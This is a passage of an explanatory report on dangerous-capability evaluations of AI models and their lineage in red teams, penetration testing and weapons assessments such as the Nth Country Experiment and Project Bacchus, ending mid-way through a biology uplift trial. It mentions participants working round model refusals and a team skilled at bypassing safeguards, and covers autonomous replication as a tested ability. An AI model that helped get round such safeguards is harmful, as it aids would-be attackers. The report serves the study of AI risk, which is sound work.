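# Tests for Dangerous AI Capabilities and Their Debt to Red Teams, Penetration Testing and Weapons Assessment

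## What the tests are and which older practices they resemble

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and several governments have founded institutes that run their own. The abilities tested include helping a novice make a pathogen, breaking into computer networks, and autonomous replication, in which an AI system acquires resources, copies itself to new machines and keeps running without human help. Armed forces, computer-security specialists and arms-control analysts were studying comparable dangers decades earlier. This report examines how much of the AI practice came from them and how much AI researchers had to build because nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose model can do.

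*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early full account of tests for dangerous capabilities. It covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It separates testing whether a model has the abilities needed to cause such harm from testing whether it is inclined to use them that way. Tests of inclination are called alignment evaluations. The distinction matters because a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if its user wants to do harm. The paper lists nine dangerous abilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, long-term planning and "self-proliferation", its term for autonomous replication.

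*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm, so skill alone does not make a capability dangerous.

### Three forms of test

The three main testing methods are automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

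Automated tasks are questions or exercises that a computer can set and mark without much human help. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates to test practical laboratory knowledge. Such sets are easy to repeat, so they can be used to track change over time. When the UK government's AI Safety Institute put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The AI Safety Institute (2024) describes these tests as broad but shallow, and uses the results to decide where experts should look more closely. Some automated tasks go beyond questions and have the model work as an agent, planning and using tools over many steps. The institute treats agent tests as a separate category, while Zhang counts them among the automated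 ones.

In expert probing, specialists spend hours or days with a model, following up whatever looks promising. They may be trying to find out what it can do, to get past the safeguards that make it refuse, or both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this method's advantage over a fixed question set is that experts can adapt to the system under test. But the results depend on who the experts are, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use, and finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

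An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people perform a task that stands in for part of a harmful project. The organisers give one group the model and let another use existing tools, usually internet search, then compare the groups' performance. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, who led the UK institute, describe the participants as "representative users", such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and write in *Our First Year* that the method is "akin to randomised control trials". Unlike the other forms of test, an uplift trial can detect when a model can provide the answer but its user cannot use it. Such trials are slow, however, and Zhang warns that their results can vary with the participants, the time allowed and the tasks chosen.

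### The vocabulary of the tests

A general-purpose model is an AI model that developers don't train for any single task and whose abilities they have to discover after training. The same chatbot can draft a letter of complaint, explain a tax form and repair a spreadsheet formula, although nobody built a component for any of these tasks. An engineer who designs a lift knows its maximum load from the drawings, but the developers of a general-purpose model have no such drawings. Shevlane and colleagues note that these models have tended to show new abilities, some of them harmful, that their developers neither intended nor foresaw.

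Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. Many months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers found that it did much better on some problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Earlier tests on those problems would have underestimated the model, partly because of how they prompted it. A poor score therefore shows the least a model can do, and better elicitation may reveal more.

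A test's result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task on average once in fifty tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.98^*k*, or about 10% for five tries and about 87% for a hundred. Zhang raises this choice between five and a hundred, and points out that the right number depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

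That imagined attacker is part of the threat model, a description of who would cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Householders make one when they choose a lock, since a passer-by who tries door handles calls for different precautions from a burglar with tools and plenty of time. Testers use a threat model to decide which abilities matter and how much of them would be too much. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on good practice, recommends that testers set the danger threshold when they design the test, before they have results to argue over.

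AI companies vary widely in how clearly they describe the attackers they guard against. Zhang collected these descriptions from the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a coding company, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Amazon, in its policy on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, described the attacker as "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia gave no description. Two companies can therefore report passing tests that sound the same but assume quite different attackers.

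Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Suppose that 30 in 100 people assemble a wardrobe correctly from the printed leaflet, and 45 in 100 do so when they can also question a chatbot. The uplift is 15 percentage points. One could also report the same result as 1.5 times as many successes, or as odds of success (successes divided by failures) about 1.9 times as high, and trials differ in which figure they report. The comparison group matters just as much, because a model that repeats what any search engine would return adds little, however alarming its answers look on their own.

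CSIS combines uplift and threat model as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, materials, staff and access the actor can use to reach it. A model may add rungs to the ladder. An expert with a laboratory starts much higher up than a novice, so the expert can get through the gate with the same added rungs that still leave the novice far below it.

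### Three older practices

A red team acts as the adversary to find weaknesses in a plan, organisation or system. Military red teams ask how an enemy would beat their own side. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, which they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces the colour to these simulations instead. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. By then red teaming covered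 much more than playing the enemy. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, distinguish between alternative analysis (building the best case against the prevailing view), simulations, and direct probes for vulnerabilities.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within agreed limits, to find its flaws. Security specialists distinguish it from the work of a cyber red team. Singh and colleagues explain that a red team also tests an organisation's people and procedures, as well as its technology. In practice the two overlap and share a history. Majumdar and colleagues date the National Security Agency's first red teams, which assessed the security of classified systems, to the 1980s. In 1997 an NSA team attacked the US military's networks in an exercise named Eligible Receiver.

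A weapons assessment is a government or expert study of whether a state or group could acquire a given weapon. The main form is the nonproliferation assessment. Analysts compare the material, facilities, money and skilled people the weapon requires with what the state or group has. Part of the difficulty of acquiring a weapon is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice or from a teacher and cannot get from written instructions. Most of these studies rely on documents and intelligence, but in the 1960s a US weapons laboratory ran a practical test with young physicists, called the Nth Country Experiment. CSIS reasons in the same way about AI and nuclear weapons. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply a centrifuge, so it brings an ordinary person no closer to a bomb. It might, however, help a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear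 industry.

People who run dangerous-capability evaluations ask what a model can do, or help someone do. Red teams, penetration testers and weapons analysts ask similarly worded questions, so the differences are easy to miss. Red teams and penetration testers attack something they want to protect, such as a war plan or a company network. In a capability evaluation, the model is the possible weapon or accomplice, and what needs protection is outside the test. Evaluators ask a penetration tester's question about the model itself only when they try to get past its safeguards. The work of weapons analysts is more similar because they also study what an actor could achieve and with what help, but they start with a known weapon and look for people who might obtain it. AI evaluators don't know in advance what the model can do, so they have to work out which harms to look for.

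### How to tell descent from resemblance

Four signs can show that an AI test derives from one of these practices: documents that cite the practice, people who moved from it into AI testing, instruments that AI testers took from it, and a question that both are used to answer.

Citations are the most direct evidence of borrowing, and they sometimes point to a source other than the expected one. Zhang writes that uplift trials draw on the randomised controlled trial of medicine and economics, which is not one of the three practices above. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) named red-teaming among the main techniques then used to find dangerous capabilities, which shows that the field borrowed at least the word. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for these evaluations, lists its closest predecessors as earlier AI question sets, Shevlane and colleagues, the AI testing organisation METR and the developers'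 own reports. Such lists are evidence against direct borrowing but do not rule it out, because authors tend to cite their own field and omit what their readers already know.

People can bring a method into a new field even if no document mentions it. Singh and colleagues describe how companies and governments hired hackers as security professionals from the 1990s onward, and how AI developers in 2022 were hiring hackers, outside experts and consultants to find faults in their models. What each recruit brings needs checking. A penetration tester who joins an AI company probably brings a way of working, but a virologist may know about viruses and nothing about how governments assess weapons programmes.

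The tools used in these tests are the clearest evidence of borrowing from older practices, because AI testers are unlikely to have reinvented them by chance. Human security specialists trained on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string, before anyone set them for a language model. People also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or measuring attack and defence, before AI testers adopted them.

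A shared question is the weakest sign that one practice borrowed from another, because people who face similar problems often reach similar answers independently. The Roman Catholic Church appointed devil's advocates to argue against candidates for sainthood long before Prussian officers played the enemy with red pieces in war games. Both practices assign someone to be the opponent, but that similarity is no reason to think the officers got the idea from the Church.

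The shared name "red-teaming" is also weak evidence of inheritance, because the term is used so loosely. According to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, some experts think attacking a model with prompts is closer to stress-testing software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, which found that the two communities work mostly apart, with their own researchers and conferences. None of the AI papers reported the preliminary stages of a cyber engagement, such as agreeing its terms with the client or scanning the target, and no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component. The paper argues that AI red-teaming should count as a branch of cyber red-teaming, but this is a proposal for how the two should work in future. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged AI evaluators in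 *AI Red Teaming* (November 2024) to build on four decades of software testing, which suggests that they had not yet fully adopted its methods.

Where the signs point to an older source, a part of a test counts as borrowed if AI testers changed it little, and as adapted if they altered it for AI. A capture-the-flag puzzle is borrowed if the model receives it just as a human player would. The uplift trial is adapted, because it keeps the control group of a medical trial but replaces the drug with a chatbot. A part counts as built if researchers devised it for AI and no one has found a documented source, though a single old memo or interview could change that classification. One test can contain all three kinds of part. Ilott and Leung recall that there was "no playbook" for an AI safety institute when theirs began, and a few paragraphs later they compare its uplift studies to a method that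 doctors had used for decades.

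## Weapons work given to outsiders: the Nth Country Experiment and Project Bacchus

Two American weapons studies set participants tasks much like those in a modern uplift trial, but without a chatbot. In the Nth Country Experiment (1964 to 1967), a nuclear weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. In Project Bacchus (1999 to 2000), a Pentagon agency had microbiologists and engineers from outside the germ-warfare field build a small plant for growing bacteria, using equipment that anyone could buy. Both studies look like forerunners of the AI tests, and both ran into problems of evidence that AI evaluators have since faced.

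### Three physicists and a library

During the 1950s American intelligence analysts tried to work out which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth in 1960, the analysts began to talk about an "Nth country" instead. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, started the Nth Country Experiment in 1964. The laboratory's exact reasons are still unclear, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that published newly declassified records of the project.

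Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), edited by one of the laboratory's weapons designers, contains the instructions given to the physicists. The purpose was to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The design had to have a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a small number of the weapons would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations. Livermore set this threshold before the work began, as is now recommended in AI evaluation, but did not quantify it.

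David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an army officer on assignment to the laboratory, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recent doctorates in physics, but Dobson had worked on atoms, Pipkorn on solids and Selden on liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had once seen an exhibit that imitated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one. At his job interview, Selden tried to recall all the nuclear physics he had learned, and he thought it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

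The physicists could read anything unclassified, as long as they recorded their sources. In an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Selden described searching the library one subject after another and stumbling across articles and books.

The physicists could also ask for help by writing, through a single contact, to a committee of laboratory staff. Each request had to state the problem precisely. The committee would then arrange a calculation, a literature search or a hypothetical test of a component, filling the role of a real government's technical departments. It played other parts of the government too. When the physicists were choosing a nuclear material, the committee told them, as the "Nth Country Treasury Department", that the country could afford only one. Another rule excluded manufacturing from the exercise by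 having the designers assume that any material could be made into any shape they specified.

The committee replied only on paper to avoid giving unintended clues, much as doctors blind a drug trial. Frank later explained to officials that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression could have shown the physicists that they were on the right track.

Working inside a weapons laboratory made isolation difficult, and Dobson and Selden kept a list of possible leaks. Selden once heard colleagues drawing on a blackboard next door, caught the word "detonation" and left. Dobson cut short a colleague who had begun to tell him what was surprising about thermonuclear weapons. The two also speculated about an unusual paperweight in someone's office, though they admitted this was probably only because they had found it in that building. They noted that they would have thought nothing of their colleagues'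 remarks if the speakers had known nothing about weapons.

The rule that requests be made in writing also slowed the work. Early on, the physicists postponed some requests and dropped others because they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary" to the senior scientists who would read them. Later they spent a good deal of time wording them. Frank thought they also missed the chance to explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of colleagues. Even so, the project took only about three person-years, spread over two and a half years.

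### Did the design work?

The team finished its report in December 1966, and the laboratory put the design through a hypothetical test the following April. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, assessed it using the laboratory's own computer programs, which the team had not been allowed to use. Government reviewers have blacked out most of Eby and Germain's critique. In the parts still legible, they say that their calculations disagreed with two of the team's figures and that its confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. They also observed that the team had picked the more difficult of two kinds of weapon partly because it was the more interesting problem, whereas a real government might prefer quick results. The team wrote that it could have finished the other kind much sooner.

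The reviewers also removed the two statements in which Frank summed up the results. The historian Alex Wellerstein worked from this censored version in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) and concluded that there was no evidence that the design was a success. The closest thing to a favourable verdict was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told the two men privately that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein found this too vague to be much use. He guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, because he doubted that three new physics PhDs had enough of the necessary skills between them.

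The records published in 2025 weaken part of his argument. They include a heavily censored account of the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to government agencies. In his introduction to the briefings, Frank said that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that it had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. A State Department official who had attended a briefing told colleagues that the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Livermore evidently did regard the experiment as a success at the time. But outsiders cannot check that judgment, because they cannot see either the yield the team predicted or the one the laboratory calculated.

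### A germ plant in the Nevada desert

Unlike the Livermore physicists, the staff of Project Bacchus built a plant. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 1998 to deal with the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, installed it in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. Bacchus is short for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures, and reports also spell it BACUS or BACHUS. In intelligence work, a signature is a trace that gives an activity away, such as an unusual purchase, a smell or waste heat.

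The agency's first purpose was to learn whether anyone could detect a small, secret germ plant. *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the military affairs website GlobalSecurity.org, describes the building as a realistic target for sensors on the ground, in aircraft and in space. The agency's spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, explained in AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* that it also wanted to know how difficult and costly such a plant would be to set up.

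Nobody on the Project Bacchus staff was an expert in germ warfare. They were microbiologists and engineers with experience common in the pharmaceutical and pesticide industries, according to Lowy (2001), in *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax*. The headline is wrong, as the article makes clear, because the team never grew anthrax. The team used two harmless bacteria that form spores, as the anthrax bacterium does. It made two production runs, in November 1999 and August 2000, which allowed the agency to compare what sensors could detect in winter and summer.

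Reports are vague about how much the plant produced. Lowy writes of "significant quantities" within weeks, and GlobalSecurity.org of a small quantity. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), the New York Times article that disclosed the project, cites Pentagon officials who said that a plant of this kind could produce pounds of deadly germs. The officials were estimating capacity, and the team had not grown such germs.

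The reports also give different costs. Lowy and AlterNet give $1.6 million, and GlobalSecurity.org gives roughly $1 million. The lower figure is for gathering the materials and making the two runs, while AlterNet's is for the whole project, which may explain the difference. None of the three breaks down its figure.

The public evidence conflicts on the original question of detection. Ritchie refused to say whether the sensors had found any signatures, and GlobalSecurity.org states that the result is not public. Lowy, however, reports as a key finding that the plant had no significant signature. She supports this with a quotation from Craig Smith, a former instructor at the army's infectious-disease institute, but does not identify him as a member of the project.

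Officials did publicise one finding, that the work had been easy. Ritchie was more careful, saying that the job required some technical knowledge and that a person like her, with no technical background, would find it difficult.

The team also stopped well short of making a weapon. It did not turn the bacteria into a form suited to an attack, because defence officials did not want to violate the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, according to Jay Davis, who had headed the agency. It did not try to develop a way of spreading them either. Davis estimated that terrorists with a similar plant could grow enough anthrax to kill perhaps 10,000 people in a large city, but said the real question was how well they could disperse it.

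### What one team can show

One team's success proves that a task is possible for people like them under the conditions they worked in, but it gives almost no idea how often other teams would succeed. If only one in twenty comparable teams could do the job, the first team to try would still have a 5% chance of success. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success therefore rules out only success rates below 5%. Likewise, a single failure would rule out only rates above 95%.

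The Livermore team was also far from typical. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory hired selectively, especially when choosing postdoctoral researchers, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The Bacchus staff had more relevant experience, since growing bacteria was a normal part of their work.

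Neither project had a comparison group. The Nth Country Experiment could show that secrecy had not stopped this team, but not how much secrecy had slowed it down. To measure that, Livermore would have needed a second team with access to classified documents. The designers expected to be compared with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, and warned that no technical comparison would be valid. Los Alamos had more people, including some of the world's best physicists, but Dobson and his colleagues had two decades of published research and knew from the start that a bomb could be built. For Bacchus, a second plant run by complete beginners would have given some idea of how much the staff's industrial experience mattered.

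Both projects also left out some of the hardest steps. Frank's report estimates that the reactor and processing plants needed for the Nth country's plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The designers did not have to obtain the plutonium or machine any parts. The Bacchus team worked with real equipment, but only on the stage that most resembles ordinary industry.

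People have nevertheless drawn large conclusions from both. A report card by the WMD Terrorism Research Center, quoted in emptywheel's *Project BACUS facility at Dugway has both fermentation and weaponization capabilities* (2011), called Bacchus the "first piece of hard evidence" that non-state groups could produce sophisticated biological weapons. But the team was not a non-state group, and it produced no weapon. Wellerstein thinks it misleading to cite the Nth Country Experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are now easy to design. He adds that it was a poor test of terrorism, because the physicists aimed for a yield that would matter to a government, while terrorists might be satisfied with a much smaller explosion and would choose a different design. In AI evaluators' terms, later readers applied the experiment's result to a threat model it was not designed to test.

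A demonstration that something is feasible also does not show that anyone intends to do it. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007), a history of how American officials judged biological threats, finds that they confused feasibility with intent as early as the Second World War. They had little intelligence about enemy programmes, so they assumed that their enemies had already done whatever Allied scientists found possible. Germany had no such programme, and Japan was working on different methods from what the Americans expected. For its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, the Department of Homeland Security tried to separate the two questions by running its model twice, once with intelligence and expert opinion about what terrorists could do, and once assuming that they could obtain every disease agent on the list.

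### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many scholars of weapons programmes think the main difficulty lies in the steps that the two projects skipped. In 1995 the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that knowledge would disappear, even if every document survived. A later generation would then have to partly reinvent the bomb rather than simply copy it.

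Their evidence comes from the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

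The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that published physics could take able people as far as a weapon design on paper, but it does not weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim about building weapons. Three people with a library did in three person-years what had once occupied a small town. However, the rules let them assume that any material could take any shape, which removed most of the work that depends on manual skill, and experienced weapons staff answered their technical requests. Frank himself did not think that documents were enough. He said at the briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb but that passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder.

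Other researchers have made the same argument about biology. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon without accumulated experience like that of the plant's workers. Kathleen Vogel (2013) criticised public discussion of the threat for neglecting basic questions, such as how advances in the life sciences change it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which she discusses in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, argues against the idea that a group needs only biological materials, scientific knowledge and equipment to make a biological weapon. Bacchus does not refute these writers, because its staff brought years of practical skill and their success cannot show what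 people without it would manage.

The main reply comes from Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that AI safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. If someone can write a skill down, it is no longer tacit, and a model can learn and explain it.

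But the Norwegian case has the same weakness as Bacchus. It is a single success, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. It also concerns chemistry, and living organisms may be harder to handle. The argument about written instructions is stronger because it doesn't depend on one person's luck. It suggests that some of what scholars call tacit knowledge just hasn't been written down yet.

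Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is bodily, such as the muscle memory needed to use a pipette, and an AI assistant probably cannot help much with it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that people could put into words but usually don't. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. A model that gives tailored instructions and draws on many disciplines could plausibly supply both the weak and communal kinds. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much of the difficulty is bodily skill. Historical cases are a poor guide to that, because nobody in them had an assistant of this kind.

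Researchers have not settled how much limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill hold back non-experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still describes these limits as significant barriers. It also reports mixed evidence from laboratory tasks and cites an analysis that describes such barriers as overstated.

### From weapons studies to uplift trials

Uplift trials share several features with the two projects, starting with the reliance on open sources. The Nth Country team had only published information to work from, much like the control group in an uplift trial. RAND (2024) also excluded classified information from its red-team study of AI and biological attacks. It did not select researchers by security clearance, although other observers had discussed the need for cleared people in such work.

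Experts still judge what the participants produce, but AI evaluators have made the judging more systematic. Eby and Germain had one design to assess and knew where it came from. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 527 red teams took part in a randomised trial with three groups, and 67 specialists assessed the results blind. The AI developer Reflection ran a much smaller trial, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from one of two models. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the participants saw only aliases for the models, and an outside firm helped to write the marking scheme. The trial had the same limitation as the Nth Country Experiment. It had no laboratory stage, and Reflection acknowledges that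 it therefore could not capture tacit knowledge or show whether the plans would work.

The choice of participants has changed more. Both older projects used trained people from neighbouring fields, while many AI trials recruit novices. In one trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. An online commentary on it, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues for going back to trained people, on the grounds that past attackers such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were not novices and that a model may be most useful to someone with some expertise and a particular gap in it. It proposes having each expert do matched tasks with and without a model, so that differences between experts matter less. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to use substitutes and assume which of the terrorists' characteristics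 matter. Livermore made a similar assumption when it let three excellent American physicists represent an unnamed country.

These similarities are not evidence that AI evaluators copied the earlier projects. The table of previous uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* starts in 2023, but this proves little because the table covers only tests of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the word "uplift" to the UK's AI Safety Institute and to a RAND framework for evaluating general-purpose AI. Neither the table nor the definition refers to the Livermore or Nevada projects. Uplift trials took their control groups from medicine and economics, and their designers could easily have come up with the other shared features on their own.

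The evidence of borrowing is much better for tacit knowledge. Sandbrink takes the idea and its subdivisions from earlier literature, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* observes that the difference between having information and having practical skill has shaped writing on the subject from the start. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether a skill would survive if nobody taught it, and AI evaluators have adapted the idea by testing whether a model can teach the skill. One of the first attempts took place at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes how employees who had never done laboratory biology tried to make harmless bacteria produce a marker molecule, while researchers recorded which steps they completed and how they used the AI, the internet, the equipment and one another.

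## Biological uplift studies, from planning exercises to a wet-lab trial

Two early studies of biological uplift, one from RAND and one from OpenAI, appeared in January 2024. Both compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and both tested written work, not laboratory work. A larger trial in 2025 made the same comparison among novices doing laboratory work, and the benefit of having a model was much harder to detect.

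### Attack plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of three researchers, called cells, role-played groups planning a biological attack. The four fictional scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. Each cell had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

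RAND called the exercise a red-team study, and its participants played the enemy, as red teams do. The study also used random assignment. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and a different language model. Mouton and colleagues credited this approach to the social sciences. They wanted to measure the difference between groups instead of relying on anecdotes about alarming answers.

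Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged biological feasibility and four judged operational feasibility. They gave provisional scores, met for two days to argue about the plans, and then scored them again. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its two feasibility scores (the square root of their product), which penalises plans whose two scores are far apart. One cell's plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

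Across the 12 main cells, plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to count as "satisfactory".

This is weak evidence of safety, because only four cells worked without a model and the people in a cell seemed to matter more than their tools. To look into this, Mouton and colleagues added three cells to one scenario. Two, made up of people who knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last despite having a model. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, came first with 5.24. Judging from its chat logs, this seems to have been due more to careful reading of scientific papers than to the model. Its plan also skipped the specialists'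 meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the study partly measured that model's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial without role-play. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked alone on five research tasks, in sessions of up to five hours. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The tasks covered five stages, from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. Each concerned a different organism or process, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish. Specialists marked the answers against a prepared scheme without knowing who had used GPT-4.

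Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a ten-point scale, than biologists without it. For students the gain was 0.25 points. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4, so these results don't show whether experts benefit more. The biologists had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

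Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons made. With ten comparisons, for example, a p-value must be below 0.5% to count as significant. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. OpenAI doubted that such strict thresholds suit this kind of study. They are meant to prevent false alarms, but in a test for danger a missed warning may do far more harm than a false one.

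The two organisations also had different ideas of a good test. Mouton and colleagues argued, as red-teamers do, that too much standardisation leads to defences that work only against the threats the planners thought of. OpenAI preferred narrow tasks with known right answers, because other researchers could repeat them and mark them objectively. The laboratory trial went further towards standardisation.

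### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of novices using language models in a physical biology laboratory. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques, but many knew some biology. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions.

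The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. After a preliminary exercise in measuring liquids, participants had three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task, on measuring RNA, came later. The organisers used unrelated, harmless materials for each task so that the steps together did not form a dangerous procedure.

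Participants received the aim of each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, teach themselves to use the equipment and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to have language models and 76 to have only the internet. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the models. The language-model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The internet-only group had search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but software blocked chatbots and AI summaries. Neither group could message anyone for help.

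The participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with code names, and staff assessed samples from both groups in mixed batches. This blinding stopped the assessors from favouring the group they expected to do better.

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and their full analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. Preregistration prevents researchers from seeing their results and then choosing the comparison that came out best. They made two changes, both before unblinding. They switched to a statistical test that suited small numbers. They also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had been able to give participants only small quantities of a key ingredient.

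The models also ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute without that protection, and avoided the problem RAND had with a model that tended to refuse requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

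### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The success rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, and dividing the first by the second gives the risk ratio:

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.0519 ÷ 0.0658 = 0.79

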